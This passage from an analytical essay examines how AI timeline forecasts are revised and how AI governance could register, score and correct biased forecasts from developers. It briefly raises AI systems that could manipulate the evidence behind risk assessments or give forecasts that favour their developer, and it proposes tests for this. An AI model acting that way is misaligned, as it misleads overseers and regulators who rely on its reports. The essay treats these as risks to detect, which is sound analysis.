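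A better way to measure common movement is to ask the same people the same question twice, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. They answered again in the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the two sets of answers, including those of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

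| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The drift in medians doesn't affect these averages, because the target year is the same in both waves and each figure is an expected value. The averages rose in all three groups, but individuals moved much less uniformly. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. Among 264 people, that would be about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If large rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

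The superforecasters also closed about half their gap with the experts, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. If they did this repeatedly, it would suggest that they give experts' views too little weight and that their revisions are partly predictable. The data so far include only one revision per person, and testing whether revisions predict later ones requires at least two.

### Was there news behind each move?

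Many of the changes followed something identifiable, often a new argument rather than a new event. Between the end of 2024 and April 2025, Lifland helped develop a model that predicted when AI would be able to code better than people. Kokotajlo, who had expected earlier dates than the model gave, found part of this work convincing and moved his median later, from 2027 to 2028. Lifland had expected later dates than the model gave, so he moved earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

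Whether a result is good news for AI progress also depends on what the forecaster expected. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but Greenblatt had seen good arguments for a much larger jump, which didn't come. After talking with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029.

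The April 2026 revision has the clearest explanation. The AI Futures Project added results from three newly evaluated models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's updated measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must handle before it could replace a company's software engineers, from three years of human work to one. The shorter doubling times follow from the data, but the change in task length is a judgement.

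Some changes had weaker grounds. Lifland doesn't remember exactly why his median fell to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines. In July 2025, he moved his forecast later, partly because of corrections to the timelines model. Anybody who had checked the model earlier could have found the errors, so by a strict definition of efficiency, that part of the revision used information that was already available, not news about AI.

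The November 2026 revision is the best case for studying how forecasters react to news, because so many people responded to the same report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in Kokotajlo's version of their model and even lower in the other versions.

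Two critics disagree about whether the reaction was too late or too strong. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the updates "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since AI companies had already described the speed-up. The August forecast partly supports this. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that the gain from AI in coding was doubling about every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Still, he had reason to discount the surveys, because METR had measured gains of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its study understated them.

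*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating their timelines too quickly. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but points out that they concern the automation of AI research. They don't show that an AI that excels at AI research would soon master everything else, which is what people with long timelines usually doubt. This is a good objection to large changes in AGI dates, but a weaker one to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

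Mowshowitz and Tadepalli could both be right, because a forecaster may react too little to scattered evidence and then too much to one striking report. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. If the November forecasts went too far, later revisions should on average move back towards later dates, and if they still didn't go far enough, towards even earlier ones. One or two more updates won't show which is true, because new events will also move the forecasts.

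### When the question changes

A forecaster's timeline can appear to change when only the event being forecast has changed. Kokotajlo's November 2020 median of 2030 was for a "point of no return", while his November 2023 median of 2027 was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The AI Futures Project now treats AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its 2026 updates also use separate milestones for coding and research. FutureSearch concedes that it is a stretch to call some of the definitions in its comparison equivalent.

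Forecasts can also change because their assumptions change. In August, the AI Futures Project decided that its future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It had been unclear whether earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of the forecasters had already assumed no slowdown. A forecaster might see a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out AGI by 2030, and a 60% chance of AGI by then if there is no such slowdown. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Assuming no slowdown raises the forecast to 60% without any new evidence.

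The expert panel's AGI date is conditional too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date of 2050 assumes that they will. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Comparing 2050 with another forecaster's unconditional median would therefore understate how late the experts expect AGI.

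The same problem affects debates between forecasters. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which the formula would convert to about a 10% chance by 2029, half of Erdil's stated figure. The difference may come from the shape of Erdil's forecast or from the different milestones, and we can't tell which from the median alone.

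The martingale property holds between any two forecasts, even if their dates are irregular or big news prompted the second, as long as the forecaster would have published a revision in either direction. It fails if forecasters publish revisions only when the news points one way. Timing within a survey can also matter. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its benchmark on 8 May 2026, three days before the panel's eighth wave closed, so most of that wave took place before the result was public.

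### What a company would have to publish

Many forecasters moved in the same direction and often cited the same evidence, but there are too few independent revisions to show that an outsider could have predicted their next move. After describing the three waves, FutureSearch's author wrote, "I kind of feel like I know what direction I'm going to update next". A forecaster who really knows that should revise immediately. But the author didn't state the direction or the expected size, so we can't count the later move as a successful prediction.

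AI companies publish even less than these forecasters, and they seldom state probabilities. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, outsiders may also be unable to tell promptly whether a prediction came true if a company keeps its most powerful systems to itself. Even a long series of such predictions could not support a test.

To create a testable record, a company would first define a precise milestone and name an outside judge with access to its internal systems. On the first day of every quarter, even if nothing had changed, it would publish its probability that AI will reach the milestone by each of several fixed dates, such as the ends of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035. It would also say whether the figures assume no deliberate slowdown. If it wanted to change the definition, it would publish one set of forecasts under both the old and the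 new wording, so that readers could separate the effects of the wording from those of news.

Each forecast should also briefly list the evidence behind any change and when the company first had that evidence. A company might learn of a breakthrough in January but not revise its published forecast until June. Its staff could have predicted the revision for five months, but the public could not.

Such a record would need about 30 independent pairs of revisions to detect a Nordhaus slope of 0.5, which is severe smoothing, with 80% power. A single forecast updated quarterly would take almost eight years to supply them, and detecting a slope of 0.3 would require nearly 90 pairs. Adding forecasts for other deadlines wouldn't shorten the wait much, because the same news moves them all. The company could get an answer sooner by also forecasting quantities with different causes, such as its electricity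 use, the price of chips and the date of a new regulation. That would show whether its forecasters revise too slowly in general, though they might still revise their AGI forecasts differently.

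## How should AI governance use forecasts with known biases?

The European Union already asks AI companies to forecast when their models will become more dangerous, in the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The chapter's text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Code's drafters assumed the chapter would apply to the roughly 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models.

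### What companies have to estimate

A company that signs the Code sorts each major risk, such as help with cyberattacks, into tiers according to what a model can do. It estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It sends all this unredacted to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. The company also reviews its framework at least once a year and logs each change and the reason for it. In a separate report on each model, it describes how versions developed over the next six months may differ from the current one.

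These rules produce part of the record that a test of rationality needs. However, nobody can score a range such as "2027 to 2032" without a probability. The company itself judges whether a model has reached a tier. Once a model has, the next estimate concerns a different tier, so the series of revisions starts again. The yearly review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it, but not whether its earlier dates were right. The public may see only a summary.

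Companies need such forecasts because some safeguards must exist before the model does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for meeting the Code, has a tier for models that can complete eight-hour machine-learning projects with a 50% success rate. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. The company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to predict when it will need that security.

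The companies' own policies rely more on thresholds than on dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for automated research, which a model would cross if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. The threshold has no date. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls automation on this scale "plausible, as soon as early 2027" but gives no probability. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but the target date for one of them, a broad upgrade of internal security, is 1 July 2027, which could be several months after such automation arrives.

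OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also use thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates the versions in force in November 2025 to April and September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these and ten other policies, and describes thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Thresholds specify what a company should do when a model reaches them, but not when that is likely to happen. California's SB 53, as Anthropic explains, requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which a company could do without forecasting a date.

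There is little public evidence that governments use AI forecasters for such decisions. The Federal Reserve study of Claude's memory for economic statistics was research, not a forecast for policymakers. The AI Office may lack the staff to evaluate forecasts from any source. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs who led its drafting wrote that nobody at the Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they called for a foresight unit.

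### How a correction can reverse a decision

Suppose a government can prepare for a dangerous AI capability at a cost of 1. If the capability arrives and the government is unprepared, the damage costs 5. Preparing prevents all of the damage. If the probability of arrival is p, waiting costs 5p on average, so preparing is cheaper when

5p > 1, which means p > 20%

If a developer puts the probability at 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5, and the government should wait. But if events to which this developer gave 10% have happened 25% of the time in the past, the government should use 25% instead. The expected loss from waiting is then 1.25, so the government should prepare.

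This correction multiplies the odds by three, from 1:9 to 1:3. For a developer who usually expects capabilities too early, the correction goes the other way. If such a developer says 30%, dividing the odds by three gives 12.5%, and the government should wait. Officials can't assume the direction of the bias in advance, because AI developers' predictions have erred in both directions.

The correction is uncertain, but for a simple choice between preparing and waiting, only the average probability matters. If the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, the average is 25%, and the government should make the same choice as if it were sure of 25%. Uncertainty can still change the decision by changing the average, for example if the government suspects that the developer has already fixed its old bias, in which case 10% would be right.

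| Chance that the old bias persists | Average probability | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.50 | Wait |
| 60% | 19% | 0.95 | Wait |
| 80% | 22% | 1.10 | Prepare |
| 100% | 25% | 1.25 | Prepare |

The two choices have the same expected loss when the correction has a two-in-three chance of being right, so a government that is less confident than that should not let the correction reverse its decision.

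A short record also calls for a smaller correction. Suppose the developer has given 10% to only 20 past events, of which five happened. A simple method is to count the developer's own figure as if it were a certain number of past cases. If it counts as ten, the estimate is

(10 × 10% + 20 × 25%)/30 = 20%

which is exactly on the threshold. If the 20 events were so closely related that they provide only as much information as four independent ones, the estimate falls to 14%. With 100 independent events and the same 25% rate, it rises to 24%. The weight of ten is a judgement about how far to trust the developer, and officials should choose it before they see the record.

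Uncertainty also makes it worth finding out more. If the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, preparing immediately costs 1. A government that could first learn the true figure would prepare if it was 40%, at a cost of 1, and wait if it was 10%, at an average cost of 0.5. Its average cost would be 0.75, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.25 for the answer, provided the answer came early enough to leave time to prepare.

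### Why caution belongs in the decision

In this example, the government prepares at 25% even though the capability will probably not arrive. It may reasonably be more cautious, because the estimated damage of 5 may leave out some harms or the damage may be irreversible. If the government counts the damage as 10, it should prepare at any probability above 10%. With a best estimate of 15%, it then makes the same decision as a government that counts the damage as 5 and believes the probability is 30%.

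Raising the forecast from 15% to 30% would lead to the same decision but would mislead everyone else who uses it. A hospital that would lose 4 if it were unprepared, and can prepare at a cost of 1, should prepare only if the probability is above 25%. Given a forecast of 30%, it would spend 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.6. Another ministry, unaware that the forecast already includes a safety margin, might double it again to 60%. The raised forecast would also fail a test for bias. Agencies should therefore publish their best estimate and state separately how much extra weight they give to the damage.

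The Code mostly separates estimates from safety margins. Companies estimate dates in their frameworks and add a safety margin later, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of uncertainties, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which gives regulators a reason to ask how accurate a company's past assessments were. But a company that knows which way its assessments usually err should correct them directly, leaving the margin to cover the remaining uncertainty.

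### Will an old bias persist?

Correcting a forecast assumes that the forecaster will repeat its old errors, but companies change their staff, methods and incentives. They also change the events they forecast. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. According to the policy's public history (Anthropic 2026), the April version clarified the threshold for automated research, and the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Forecasts from February and June may therefore be about different events.

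This is a good reason to make a correction smaller, but not to ignore the record. Using the developer's 10% unchanged also requires an assumption, that the bias has disappeared. Officials can reduce the risk by relying on recent forecasts about similar subjects and by checking whether the correction would have improved the latest forecasts.

A model update can suddenly change an AI forecaster's bias, which makes the problem worse than it is with company executives. The problem is also easier to manage, because testers can immediately run the new version on hundreds of questions that resolved after its training data ended, while executives can't repeat their forecasts in the same way.

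### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A published forecast can also affect the event it describes. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) offers a framework for when prediction markets have this effect, but doesn't measure how much they change outcomes. The effect should be strongest when a probability is public and credible, stays at its new level, and reaches people who are trying to guess what others will do. Donors, party leaders and journalists seem to respond more than ordinary voters. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the odds on the market Polymarket that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko claims only that the odds became part of the information people acted on, not that they caused the panic among party leaders.

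For AI policy, the greater danger may be correcting a warning that seemed too high only because it prevented the harm it predicted. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack is 25% without new safeguards and 5% with them. If an agent forecasts 25% and the government introduces the safeguards, then over many such cases attacks will happen 5% of the time, and a tester will find that the forecasts were 20 points too high. If officials then correct the next warning from 25% to 5%, they will decide not to introduce safeguards, and the risk will return to 25%.

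One solution is to forecast the capability's arrival instead of the damage, because a government's preparations barely affect when it arrives. Another is to ask for two probabilities of damage, one with the safeguards and one without. These paired forecasts take longer to test because only one of the two situations occurs in each case. The cases without safeguards may also differ from the others, since governments tend to act where the risk looks highest.

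Companies have more direct control over what they predict. Anthropic publishes its safety goals partly as a "forcing function", meaning that the public deadlines are supposed to help it meet them. It can also move the deadlines. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of one security project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff to work on something else. Meeting such goals shows that a company can carry out its plans, but it is little evidence of how well the company forecasts technology. Testers should keep predictions about a company's own actions separate from predictions about what AI will be able to do.

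### How scoring changes what forecasters report

The Brier score rewards honesty in a forecaster who cares only about the score. If the forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the average score will be

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

by the forecaster's own beliefs. The first part doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when f equals p.

A developer may care about more than its score once a government acts on its forecast. In the decision example, the government prepares if the probability is above 20%, and preparing may include rules that are expensive for the developer. A developer that believes 25% could report 19%. This would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.0036 (0.06²) and might help it avoid the rules. Outsiders would need about 400 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of six percentage points. Scoring therefore can't ensure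 that a developer reports its true belief if the government decides whether to regulate it based on its forecast alone. Officials should combine the forecast with evidence that the developer doesn't control, and be suspicious if many of its forecasts fall just below the threshold.

Forecasters who expect to be scored may also become vague or stop publishing. In its archive of *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic gives its confidence in meeting targets as "moderate" or "high", which nobody can convert into a Brier score without guessing the probabilities. Regulators can prevent vagueness by requiring a probability for each of several fixed dates. If a company leaves one out, the regulator can use an outside panel's estimate instead, so the company gains little by omitting it. Regulators should also judge companies on long records and not penalise single misses.

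Some companies will have legitimate reasons to keep a forecast secret, because a candid one could reveal their plans to rivals or move their share price. They could file the forecast with the regulator and publish it after the forecast date has passed. That would preserve the record and limit the forecast's effect on the outcome, but nobody outside the regulator could use the forecast until then.

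### Asking a company's AI about the company

If a government asks Claude when Anthropic will cross a dangerous threshold, Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it developed Claude. Training could bias a model's forecasts in favour of its developer, or against it if the developer tried hard to prevent favouritism. The studies of AI forecasters' bias described so far did not test for this.

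A test could ask models from two companies the same questions about both companies. Suppose both models give OpenAI an average 40% chance of meeting its safety deadlines, while Anthropic's model gives Anthropic a 70% chance and OpenAI's model gives it 60%. Anthropic's model is ten points more favourable to its own developer, after adjusting for the two models' forecasts about OpenAI. That gap could come from bias towards Anthropic or from better knowledge of it, and only the outcomes can show which model was more accurate. A second test would use invented cases that are identical except for the company's name, so that knowledge of real events matters less.

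Anthropic's own policy describes a more serious version of the problem, in which AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and may also be able to manipulate the evidence, by the time AI can automate research. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage. Officials who want an AI forecast about a developer should at least include models from other developers, and should also consult people because different models share many errors.

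### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Problem it fixes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Registered forecasts with all revisions | Companies forget or reword failed predictions | Companies still grade themselves |
| Independent resolution | Companies decide whether their own predictions came true | The forecasts may still be biased |
| Scoring by outsiders | Nobody knows the direction or size of the bias | Small samples, and forecasts shaded to avoid rules |
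| Combination with markets or panels | Officials depend on one interested source | Everyone may lack the same information |

Anthropic's archive shows what registration can achieve, because it preserves each goal's original wording, target date, later changes and result. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Claude's safeguards that did at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic reports that its system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, almost three months before the deadline. That goal had a fairly clear test, although Anthropic ran it. Other results depend more on the company's judgement. It says it "broadly achieved" one security project while paying less attention than planned to physical security. It also retired a goal on Claude's alignment 18 days after the target date,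 and acknowledged that some testing was less extensive than intended. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle, which is a reason to have someone outside the company judge the results.

Anthropic's rules for external reviewers could serve as a model for judging forecasts independently. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The company's policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can request a public or private review at other times. The reviewers assess the company's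 reasoning and evidence, and a regulator could also ask them to decide whether earlier forecasts came true.

Outsiders can find errors that an AI developer missed. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) notes that one respondent never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and assumes that Anthropic will make this clear in a revised report. METR could check this because it read the individual answers as well as the published summary.

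Panels provide a second opinion but may not settle the decision. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. With the costs in the decision example, a government using the experts' median would be indifferent between preparing and waiting, and one using the superforecasters' median would wait. The medians were closer, at 20.5% and 18%, when the groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. A government could therefore plan to reconsider its decision if AI passed such a test.

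The groups were much further apart on extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5%, and the experts' were above 18%. At 0.5%, preparing is worthwhile only if it would prevent losses more than 200 times its cost, while at 18% about six times is enough. A government shouldn't simply average the two groups' forecasts, because there were so few participants and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

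Prediction markets can add information that neither the company nor a panel has, but officials should choose them for their accuracy rather than their fame. Nechepurenko cites a study in which the Iowa Electronic Markets beat opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. In the 2024 election, however, the most prominent market was the least accurate. On questions about AI companies, employees might trade on what they know, which would make prices more informative but also let them profit from delaying or speeding up the event.

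Regulators should start by registering forecasts, because nobody can reconstruct an honest forecast after the outcome is known. The AI Office already receives companies' estimates and the reasons for each change. If it also required probabilities for fixed dates, it could start building a record of forecasts before it had the staff to score them.
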